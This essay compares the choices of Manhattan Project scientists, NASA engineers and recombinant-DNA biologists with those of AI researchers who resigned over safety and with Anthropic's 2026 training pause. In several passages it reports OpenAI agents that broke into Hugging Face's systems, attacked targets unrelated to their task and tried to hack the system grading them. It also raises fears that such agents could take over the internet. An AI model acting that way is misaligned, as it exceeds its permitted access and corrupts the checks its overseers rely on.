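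Franck and colleagues argued that secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years, because physicists everywhere understood the basic science. They thought other countries might catch up in three or four years, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later. They believed that only an international agreement could prevent an arms race, and that other countries would be less likely to trust the United States to propose one after a surprise attack on Japan. They wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations.

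They also argued that if an arms race was inevitable, the United States should delay its start for as long as possible, because the delay would give the country time to build a larger lead. Many people have instead treated inevitability as a reason to hurry.

Franck took the report to Washington the next day. An aide told him, falsely, that Secretary of War Stimson was out of town (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *The Franck Report*, 2017). Arthur Compton attached a note complaining that the committee had ignored the lives the bomb would save, and that unless the bomb was used in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what the next war would be like. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted most of the report, later compared the experience to living behind "a kind of soundproof wall".

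On 16 June a panel of four senior scientists, Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer, told the government they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The Science Panel disclaimed any special competence in political and military problems, much as Franck's committee had, but both groups still gave advice. The government followed the panel's advice, which agreed with what its own committee had recommended two weeks earlier.

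Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, then wrote a petition. In a cover letter of 4 July 1945, he pointed out that people condemned ordinary Germans for failing to protest against the Nazis, and argued that scientists who kept silent would have less excuse. His first draft opposed any use of the bomb in the war. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), asked President Truman not to use it unless he had published the terms of surrender and Japan had refused them. Szilard and 69 others in Chicago signed it.

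The petition did worse elsewhere. *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), another article from the museum, recounts that many people signed it at Oak Ridge before the military stopped its circulation on the grounds that it revealed the existence of a usable weapon. Edward Teller meant to collect signatures at Los Alamos, but Oppenheimer told him that scientists had no business meddling in politics. A few weeks earlier, Oppenheimer had advised the government to use the bomb. He could have replied that the government had asked for his advice, but if only invited scientists may speak, the government chooses who can object to its decisions.

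Szilard sent the petition through official channels, as Groves required. It passed from Compton to Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, and then to Groves, who held it until August. Stimson's assistant then filed it as secret. Groves also looked for evidence that Szilard had broken the law, and found none. Few of the other signers continued in weapons work after the war, some because they did not get security clearance and others because they no longer wanted to. Postwar Army files sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important". Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, concludes that officials probably used these lists for retaliation, though the lists alone do not prove it.

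In the same week, the laboratory's director, Farrington Daniels, polled its scientists at Compton's request. Each voter read five options and put the number of the one closest to their own view in an envelope. About two thirds of the academic staff he asked took part. The table gives the results from *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945).

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
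| Use the bomb in whatever way would bring surrender soonest at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
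| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Gizmodo noted that people soon read these results in opposite ways. 87% chose one of the first three options, which all allowed full military use in the end, but 85% chose something other than the most effective immediate attack. The most popular option was the vaguest, because a "military demonstration in Japan" could mean a blast over an empty bay or the destruction of a naval base.

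On either reading, the ballots show far more doubt than the scientists' careers do. In Chicago, 127 people voted for at least a demonstration first, and 70 signed the petition. The two groups were not quite comparable, because the petition made a different demand and some signers worked in a laboratory that Daniels had not polled. Still, some scientists were probably willing to express doubt in a sealed envelope but not to sign their names to it. None of them seems to have resigned because of these doubts.

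A resignation from Chicago that summer would not have delayed the bomb, and the secrecy rules would have prevented the scientist from explaining the resignation to the public. Most of these scientists wanted a say in what the government did with the bomb and did not object to having built it. They had a better chance of getting that say as employees, though the chance turned out to be tiny.

### Open letters and earlier resignations

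Employees of AI companies can speak in public much more freely, though they have had to press for this. In June 2024, 13 current and former workers with ties to OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed an open letter claiming a "right to warn". According to Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter*, they wrote that without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies accountable, but that broad confidentiality agreements blocked them. They also said the companies had "strong financial incentives" to limit oversight, The Spokesman-Review reported.

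They had a recent example from OpenAI. A few weeks earlier, Vox had revealed that the company used its exit papers to threaten departing staff, who could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to promise never to criticise it. OpenAI was using money to keep objectors quiet, whereas Groves had relied on espionage law. OpenAI dropped the policy after the article appeared.

Jan Leike complained about OpenAI's priorities the same spring. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, the head of safeguards research at Anthropic, also resigned publicly. NE Herald's *'World in peril'* described his letter as reflective and poetic. Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* quotes him as writing that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He also wrote that staff constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most.

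Many commentators took Sharma's letter to mean that Anthropic had compromised on safety. He might have meant that, but he also wrote that the world was in peril from "a whole series of interconnected crises" and not from AI alone. The letter is good evidence that a senior safety researcher was unhappy, but weak evidence about any particular decision.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the first and longest stage of training an AI model, and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

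According to Nolan, he wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger well, but believed that no one else would act responsibly, "so they must do it themselves, despite the risk". This is the "someone worse" argument. He had joined Anthropic partly because of its reputation for safety, and was leaving because he no longer accepted that argument.

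Coxon also denied that the warnings were marketing. He wrote that executives and senior researchers often phrased things to sound sensible in the press but expressed fear in private. He urged other researchers to ask whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or "call for different conditions". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon was leaving the industry altogether, but his appeal did not require others to leave.

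MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) put the posts' reach at more than 100 million overnight. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), by the blogger paddo, the first post had 169 million views by 13 September, compared with 6 million for Leike's resignation and about one million for Sharma's. X counts a view whenever a post appears on a screen, so the number of people who read it will be much lower. Fortune (2026) reported that within about two days Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had called for a treaty on superintelligence.

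In a reply to Coxon, Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He thought Anthropic was trying its best but was "not clearly on track to" have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks recommended Coxon's posts and described the danger in similar terms. According to paddo, Dario Amodei told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed.

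According to paddo, the posts spread because these replies turned one person's claim into something the company's own staff had confirmed. The researcher Nathan Lambert, writing in Interconnects, gave more weight to timing. He wrote that public anxiety about AI had been rising for months, that fear attracts attention, and that Coxon had no idea how large a reaction he would cause. Both explanations are plausible, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems only that summer. If Lambert is right, researchers deciding whether to resign cannot predict how much attention resigning will bring. Someone who looked at Sharma's case in August would have expected very little attention.

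### How much the warning is worth

Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, according to Mills (2026), who interviewed him for *Scoop*. Paddo cites accounts of a shorter stay, from a report that he joined in July and from critics who say he was there for six weeks. He also worked on making models more capable, not on safety. His main claim was about what his colleagues believed, which a newcomer can learn in a few months of conversation, and several longer-serving colleagues confirmed it. His short tenure and his role would matter a great deal if he had claimed to have found a flaw in Anthropic's safety tests.

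Sceptics also noticed that The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before Coxon's first post, and that three AI policy accounts shared the post within 15 minutes. He had evidently planned the announcement with the press. Companies often do the same for product launches, so the planning shows that he wanted attention but has no bearing on whether he was right.

A more serious problem is that Coxon told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, which seems to conflict with his statement that the company was not acting responsibly. He was worried about the future, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". The two statements are compatible if he thinks that racing towards superintelligence without a plan for controlling it is itself irresponsible, however carefully the company follows its own procedures.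 In that case, he is objecting to a strategy Anthropic openly defends, not exposing the hidden scandal that some readers expected.

In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) objected that Coxon gave the public nothing to act on, since he provided no documents, named no projects and proposed no law. The journalist Ian Krietzberg, whom Forlini quotes, said that Coxon was not blowing the whistle, because he revealed no private information. This criticism is mostly fair, though Coxon did write that a solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", and that no private company should launch the final stage of AI development on its own authority. He did not say who would impose such a ban, how anyone would check compliance, or what would end it.

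A warning can be true without a worked-out remedy, though one would have made the posts more useful. Thiokol's engineers were right about the O-rings before they had a better joint. Franck's committee did offer a detailed proposal, but it made no difference.

### Staying to make a difference

The day after Coxon resigned, *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026), on the website Chat GPT Is Eating the World, asked whether everyone would be better off if he had stayed and helped Anthropic deal with the danger. Companies need worried people involved in their decisions. If those people leave, the company will replace them, perhaps with people who worry less. Marks gives a similar reason for staying, writing that he hopes his safety research will make extinction less likely.

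The point about replacement can also count against staying. If a company can easily find someone as good at building models, it may also be able to find someone as good at making them safe. The argument for staying works only for people who would push harder for caution than their replacements. That is plausible for Hubinger, since few people have his experience, but much less plausible for an ordinary engineer who never attends the meetings where managers decide what to release.

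Suppose a worried researcher who stays has a 5% chance of persuading the company to take a precaution that cuts the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 9%. Staying then reduces the risk by 0.05 percentage points on average. If a replacement would have a 3% chance of the same success, the researcher's presence accounts for only 0.02 of those points. Resigning publicly would be the better choice if it had a 1% chance of bringing about a law that cuts the risk from 10% to 7%, an average reduction of 0.03 points. Nobody can measure these chances, and small changes in them can reverse the answer, so researchers can find plausible numbers to justify whichever choice they already prefer.

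The physicist Michael Nielsen is suspicious of the reasons people give for working on AI when they fear it. Nielsen, who worked at Los Alamos in the 1990s, though not on weapons, spoke before a screening of *Oppenheimer* in August 2023 to an audience that included many AI workers. In the talk, *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'* (Nielsen, 2023), he asked what moral choices are open to people who work on a technology they think may be very destructive. He had often met people who feared AI and worked on it anyway. Some of their reasons seemed sincerely thought out, but all too often they seemed "self-serving or self-deceiving". He preferred to understand the bomb scientists before judging them, and was not yet sure what choices he would recommend.

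Nielsen thinks the arguments people now use to defend the Manhattan Project played little part in most participants' early thinking. These arguments are that it saved lives, that nuclear deterrence has kept the peace, and that somebody was bound to build a bomb. Rotblat's colleagues joined to stop Hitler and then found other reasons to continue. A reason that appears only after the original one has failed may still be good, but it deserves more suspicion. AI researchers could check whether their own reasons have changed by writing down why they joined and what would make them leave, and rereading it each year.

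The record of 1945 is discouraging for people who hope to influence an organisation from inside. Franck's committee stayed, and nobody in power listened. The four scientists who had the government's attention used it to support the military. Rotblat's departure did not affect the bomb either. He and the Chicago scientists achieved more after the war, when they could speak in public. Members of Franck's circle founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and Rotblat helped to start the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. He received the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

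AI workers can already speak in public without resigning. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement on slowing development, called for an international effort, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Marks signed the statement and wrote that many AI company staff "desperately want to slow down".

Groves tried to stop Szilard's petition, whereas Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei, Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist all signed the statement. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios. The executives' support makes the request harder for the government to ignore. It also means that employees took little risk by signing, and that the signatures are weak evidence of how many would have opposed their managers. The signers accepted that no company could realistically slow down alone, so they did not ask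 their own employers to do anything before governments acted.

### Pay

People may also stay because they are paid extremely well. At a party, Nielsen met a senior employee of an AI start-up who put the chance of extinction from AI at about 50%. When he asked why they worked there, the employee said that "in the meantime I get to have a nice house and car". This person did not need a historic mission to stay, but apparently believed that leaving would not change the odds, because few people would trade their own life for a house.

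The sums have grown since then. With Anthropic valued at close to $2 trillion, an employee who held one in every 100,000 shares would have a stake worth about $20 million. Marks lists "commercial incentives" first among the reasons AI developers continue. He was writing about developers in general, so he may have meant the companies' need for revenue more than their employees' personal wealth.

Coxon resigned two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up" the company's valuation. His leaving before the shares vested is strong evidence that he was sincere, and it shows that the prospect of money does not keep everyone from leaving. However, he kept his shares in OpenAI, which was also preparing to go public, so he was probably giving up a second fortune rather than his only one. Somebody with a family and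 no earlier shares would face a harder choice.

Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety had been at their companies for years, and had presumably received their shares. If pay keeps worried people in their jobs, more of them should leave just after they receive a large block of shares or a stock-market listing lets them sell. If they stay because they think they can reduce the danger, those dates should make little difference. The companies have the records to check this, but no obvious reason to publish the results.

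The bomb scientists are a useful comparison because they had no financial stake in the bomb. Nearly all of them stayed, and pay was not among the reasons Rotblat heard. So people can carry on with work that troubles them without large financial rewards. But the bomb scientists had a war to win, and some were protecting their careers, which is another kind of self-interest. Their behaviour does not show that AI researchers would stay if their company shares were worthless.

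### Those who agreed and stayed

Hubinger and Marks publicly accepted a warning about their own employer, then went back to work. Unlike the shuttle managers who discounted their engineers' fears, they took the warning seriously, at least about the general danger. Their difference from Coxon must come from something other than how dangerous they think AI is.

Paddo concludes that the disagreement was about who should be in control and "was never about the danger". Stanciuc sees "a trap" rather than hypocrisy, in which everybody believes that stopping would hand the lead to whoever worries least. Part of the explanation is simply that Coxon's job was to make models more capable, while Hubinger and Marks work on making them safe. If all three wanted only to reduce the risk, it could make sense for Coxon to leave and the other two to stay. Their replies are therefore weak evidence that a sense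 of mission has raised the risk they will accept.

The people who replied were also a small and unusual group. Most of those who publicly agreed with Coxon already worked on AI safety, so they had less need to justify staying than colleagues who did the same work as him. A pretraining researcher who believed Hubinger's 10% figure and stayed would have to think that Anthropic's lead made everyone safer, that AI's benefits justified the danger, or that the salary did. Few of these researchers have publicly given their reason.

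Coxon's interview bears on the first of these beliefs. He told Mills that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China" at Anthropic, which helped people to justify pushing ahead. If he is right, the staff judged the danger of AI soberly but exaggerated their rivals' carelessness. A heroic story could have this effect, because a story about exceptional people also needs others who cannot be trusted. But Coxon had recently come from OpenAI and may have been especially inclined to defend his former colleagues there, though he criticised them too. He also qualified his remark with "maybe", and he was describing a few months' impressions.

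Amodei's agreement is harder to explain than Hubinger's. He cannot say that someone less careful would fill his place, and he can change what Anthropic does without resigning. He agreed with most of what Coxon said, but in his essay on pacing that week he ruled out a halt to training. Coxon had written that a private company should not be making such a decision at all, and Amodei did not agree with him on this.

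## When a sense of mission makes researchers more careful

A sense of mission could also make people more cautious, because an accident might end a project they care about. For example, staff might value a project's success at 100 and see a 10% chance that an accident will end it. If a safety delay would halve that chance, and they count the delay itself as a loss of 1, it raises the project's expected value from 90 to 94, so they should accept it. If they valued success at only 10, the lower risk would be worth 0.5 to them, which is less than the loss from the delay, so they should carry on without it.

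A rival can reverse this result. If there is a 10% chance that somebody else will win during the delay, and the staff would then consider their own work worthless, the expected value with the delay falls to 84.5. Even devoted staff should then skip the delay. Giving up is worth nothing with or without a rival, however much the staff care. A sense of mission should therefore make people work more carefully, at least when they are not afraid of losing a race, but it should not make them abandon the goal.

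### After the Apollo fire

Gene Kranz, a flight director in Houston, called his flight controllers together on the Monday after the fire that killed three astronauts in January 1967. According to his 2000 memoir, he told them that they had been too eager to keep to the schedule, that nobody had demanded a halt, and that they themselves were the cause. He said that from then on two words would describe them, "tough and competent". Tough meant being accountable for what they failed to do as well as what they did, and competent meant never taking anything for granted. He told them to write the words on their office blackboards and never erase them.

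Kranz made caution a condition of belonging to Mission Control without asking anyone to care less about reaching the Moon, so a controller who called for a halt would be serving the mission. But he published his account of the speech 33 years later, after the Moon landings had made his team famous, and he may have improved the wording. His controllers also had not designed the spacecraft, so a speech to them could not make it safer.

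After the Apollo 1 fire, engineers fitted a hatch that opened outwards in seconds, replaced nylon with a fireproof glass-fibre cloth, and mixed nitrogen into the cabin's oxygen on the launch pad. Frank Borman, an astronaut who had served on the investigating board, went to the factory to oversee the changes. No Apollo crew flew until October 1968, nearly 21 months after the fire. NASA used the time to launch three Apollo missions without crews, and the lunar lander was behind schedule anyway, so the redesign delayed the Moon landing by much less than 21 months.

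Ten weeks after that first crewed flight, Borman commanded Apollo 8 on its flight to the Moon. The Saturn V had flown only twice, both times without a crew. On the second flight, two engines had shut down early and another had failed to restart. Engineers believed they had fixed these faults. NASA had also heard that the Soviet Union might send people around the Moon first. The fire made NASA much less willing to risk another fire, but it does not seem to have lowered the agency's tolerance for risk in general.

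NASA also had a practical reason to prevent a second fire, which might have led Congress to cancel Apollo. NASA staff made up most of the board that investigated the first fire, but Congress held hearings and set up a permanent panel to advise the agency on safety.

### The recombinant DNA pause

Biologists paused a line of research in the 1970s before it had hurt anyone. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents. In 1971 another scientist, Robert Pollack, called Berg to object, and Berg postponed the experiment.

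Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found an easy way to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. In July 1974 Berg, Cohen, Boyer and eight others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. The signatories included some of the people most likely to become famous for the work.

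In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, with a few lawyers and some journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to restart most of the research, with stricter precautions for experiments they estimated to be more dangerous. For riskier experiments, scientists would use sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. A few experiments remained off limits, such as those using DNA from the most dangerous microbes. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued rules based on the agreement for the research it funded.

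The scientists had motives besides conscience. Lawyers at the meeting warned them that they could face lawsuits if an experiment injured a laboratory worker, and many feared that Congress would write the rules if they did not. They also gave up little by pausing. The pause lasted about seven months, everyone stopped together, and little money depended on the results. Boyer did not co-found Genentech, the company that turned the technique into a business, until 1976.

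Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had decided both to impose the pause and to lift it. The organisers had also kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Sheila Jasanoff and two colleagues later argued that these omissions turned a public question about what people should do with a new power into a technical one about containing bacteria, which it seemed natural for experts to answer.

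Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, showed that people outside the field could also judge the risks of recombinant DNA research. In 1976 the city council halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and asked a board of local people, none of whom worked on recombinant DNA, to review them. The hearings delayed the experiments by several months. The board then recommended letting the research go ahead with some extra safeguards, which was much the same conclusion that scientists had reached at the Asilomar conference.

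Later tests suggested that the danger was low, and the government relaxed its rules. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to think the pause was a mistake. But nobody had done those tests in 1974, and a seven-month delay was worth it to find a safer way to work.

### The mission to prevent a catastrophe

People who work on AI safety have a heroic story of their own, in which a few people see a danger that everyone else has missed and must prevent it. *Path to victory* (2026), a post that grew out of a training fellowship in Sydney, proposes that very few people can take "heroic responsibility" for the whole problem, while the rest should choose one thing they can do well. The phrase comes from a Harry Potter story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. It means taking responsibility for an outcome even if it is officially someone else's job.

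Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied the AI safety community through its web forums, careers advice, forecasts, research and prize competitions. They argued that the community's moral convictions and its claims to knowledge support each other. They began with an imaginary student who reads about superintelligence in a campus group, decides to spend a career reducing the danger, and joins a technology company that builds large language models. A story about preventing a catastrophe can therefore lead people to work for companies that might cause one.

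In a podcast interview, Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, the study's lead author said more bluntly that the community had created a "self aggrandizing hero narrative", and she worried about how history would remember it. She gave the example of marking text so that people could tell an AI had written it, which she thought was a useful, limited repair that did not need a story about saving the world. But she also called most of her interviewees "very earnest". In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), she recalled people who wore the effective altruism movement's merchandise while saying they just liked the community.

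The research shows how the story spreads and gains influence, but it did not measure whether believers accept more or less risk. Ahmed also described many of the community's fears as speculative, which was easier to argue in 2024, before OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems.

Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years in overlapping movements, told Hendrix that profit was at most half the explanation for the leading AI companies. Torres pointed out that two of DeepMind's founders believed superintelligence would be a turning point in history before Google bought the company. This is good evidence of why people founded these companies, but much weaker evidence of why thousands of employees work there now.

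Members of the community have also argued about heroism. *Taking ethics seriously and enjoying the process*, a talk to effective altruist student organisers, called for more heroic responsibility, within firm limits. A commenter replied that the track record of heroic responsibility seemed "quite bad". The commenter wrote that people who feel responsible for everything hurry, cut corners and neglect dull but necessary work such as management. They may also accept a gamble because even a 1% chance of success would justify it, when the real chance is 0.0001%. The speaker answered that people who take too little responsibility do more harm, but that harm from inaction is harder to see. Both relied on examples, which are easy to find for either view.

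*Freaking out about x-risk doesn't help*, another post from the community, calls it delusional to think one person can fix the problem alone, and recommends doing a small part. Other responses concern the community's isolation. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers who built their own intellectual world escaped academia's baggage but perhaps lost some of its strengths. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) responds to Ahmed's study with a code of conduct under which researchers would publish their work and disclose the results of attempts to break it, so that outsiders would not have to rely on trust and reputation.

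The safety story clearly makes people listen to general warnings about AI, but its effect on the risk they will accept is less predictable. It can lead them to demand a halt or, through the "someone worse" argument, to build the technology themselves. In November 2026 members of the community were debating whether AI companies should "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". The writer Scott Alexander argued against stopping, while the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued for it, though all three take the danger seriously.

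### Anthropic slows down

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly, partly because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors. He thought this had made progress drastically faster since about that summer. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems, attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He asked every company to act as if the incident had been its own.

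He also promised to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as Anthropic employees. In November he announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from that month until January. Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, from theft. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), no incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if necessary. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

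Anthropic will also try out a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making later models more capable.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how long these measures would delay AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought this estimate slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so much of its progress does too. The 14-day wait would slow progress more if Anthropic continued it while AI was rapidly improving itself, because researchers would lack their best tool after every advance. Lifland expects it to postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about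 four.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", and he and Lifland can both be right. If Anthropic is three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks is about half its lead. A delay can therefore set a company back substantially and still barely postpone the danger for everyone else. Lifland's estimate does not measure whether the next model will be safer. Better security could prevent a theft even if dangerous capabilities arrived on almost the same date. But a company that says it needs a higher safety standard should be able to show afterwards that it met that standard.

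In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumed that six more generations of models would pass before Anthropic lost control. Waiting 14 days for each generation would then give humanity at most 84 extra days. He compared AI developers to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who ought to stop but only slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

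Amodei wants the law to impose a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days, on every frontier company. Lifland estimates that this would postpone the automation of AI research by about two months, if it applied to every improvement from January 2027. Häggström objects that Anthropic should not make a longer wait depend on its rivals, because anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance of delaying it. That principle is hard to dispute if waiting would delay the danger, but if rivals carried on at full speed, a long wait at Anthropic might mainly change which company reached it first.

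### Who decides the pace

The political scientist Dave Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but does not want him to set the pace. Karpf (2026) responded to the September essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, before Anthropic announced the delay. He argued that Amodei put his commercial ambitions ahead of his concern, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

Karpf also doubted that evaluators inside the company could restrain it. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires banks to have those supervisors and backs them with the threat of heavy fines. A company that invites evaluators in can send them away. Karpf expected evaluators who earned a fifth as much as the engineers around them to eventually apply for jobs at the company. He compared the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to restrain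 its client Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001.

Amodei partly answered this objection in his November essay. He proposed, in a passage that Lifland quotes, that the government should be able to block both the release of a dangerous model and its training inside the company. Such a law would take the final decision away from him. Until it exists, Anthropic decides how long to wait and when its own work is good enough for it to resume.

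Outsiders also struggle to tell how much the company has given up by pausing. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose a fake pause. Evaluators with access to the training schedule could settle the question without an employee having to risk their job.

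When recruits say they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this approach but suspects that some candidates may praise a practice to show that they would fit in. He also points out that Anthropic tries to lead on capability to lead on safety, which pushes its rivals to race on both. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field.

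Investors did not punish the delay either. It came soon after the largest initial public offering on record, which had raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Rumours had spread that weekend that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, so the delay may not explain the rise. Still, this is some evidence that a company can slow down without its valuation collapsing, though investors might react very differently to an indefinite halt.

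Critics were also pressing Anthropic to act. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had just declared that the company was not a safe laboratory. The delay may owe as much to these critics as to the company's sense of mission.

### What makes stopping possible

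The table compares three pauses with two cases in which people went ahead.

| Case | Concrete hazard | Who could stop the work | Outside review | Credit for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo after the fire, 1967–68 | Three deaths | NASA's managers | Congressional hearings | High, because another fire could have ended Apollo |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A tumour virus in gut bacteria | Each scientist | Little until 1976 | Public respect, and perhaps fewer laws |
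| Anthropic, 2026 | OpenAI's agents attacking real systems | Amodei | Evaluators the company invited | Praise, recruits and no fall in the share price |
| Los Alamos after Germany's surrender, 1945 | None that the staff could see | The government | None, because of secrecy | None |
| *Challenger*, 1986 | Damaged O-rings | Managers at Thiokol and NASA | None on the night | None, and managers resented the delay |

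A concrete hazard is evidently not enough, since Thiokol's engineers had seen the damage to the O-rings but lacked the authority to act on it. Berg could postpone his own experiment without anyone's permission, and Amodei can delay a model, but most of Anthropic's researchers have no more power over a model's release than Thiokol's engineers had over the shuttle launch.

Outside review had little to do with the pauses at Asilomar and Anthropic, where insiders acted first. It matters more when insiders want to resume, because their eagerness may make them too easily satisfied with their own precautions. Cambridge's residents provided this check for recombinant DNA, but nobody with the power to say no will provide it for Anthropic in January.

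Five cases cannot show which of these conditions matters most, because a visible hazard often brings outside review and public credit, and other historians might choose different cases. In all three pauses, everyone involved expected to continue, which the table doesn't show. NASA still meant to reach the Moon by 1970, the biologists wanted to restart their experiments, and Anthropic planned to begin training in January. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was similar, since the company went on to release a successor.

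Joseph Rotblat is an exception because his mission ended when the threat of a German bomb did. A mission to cure disease or reach superintelligence safely has no comparable point at which outside events would make the researchers' work unnecessary.

When a programme has ended altogether, people outside it have usually made the decision. President Nixon gave up America's biological weapons, and Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider over the objections of the physicists who wanted to use it.
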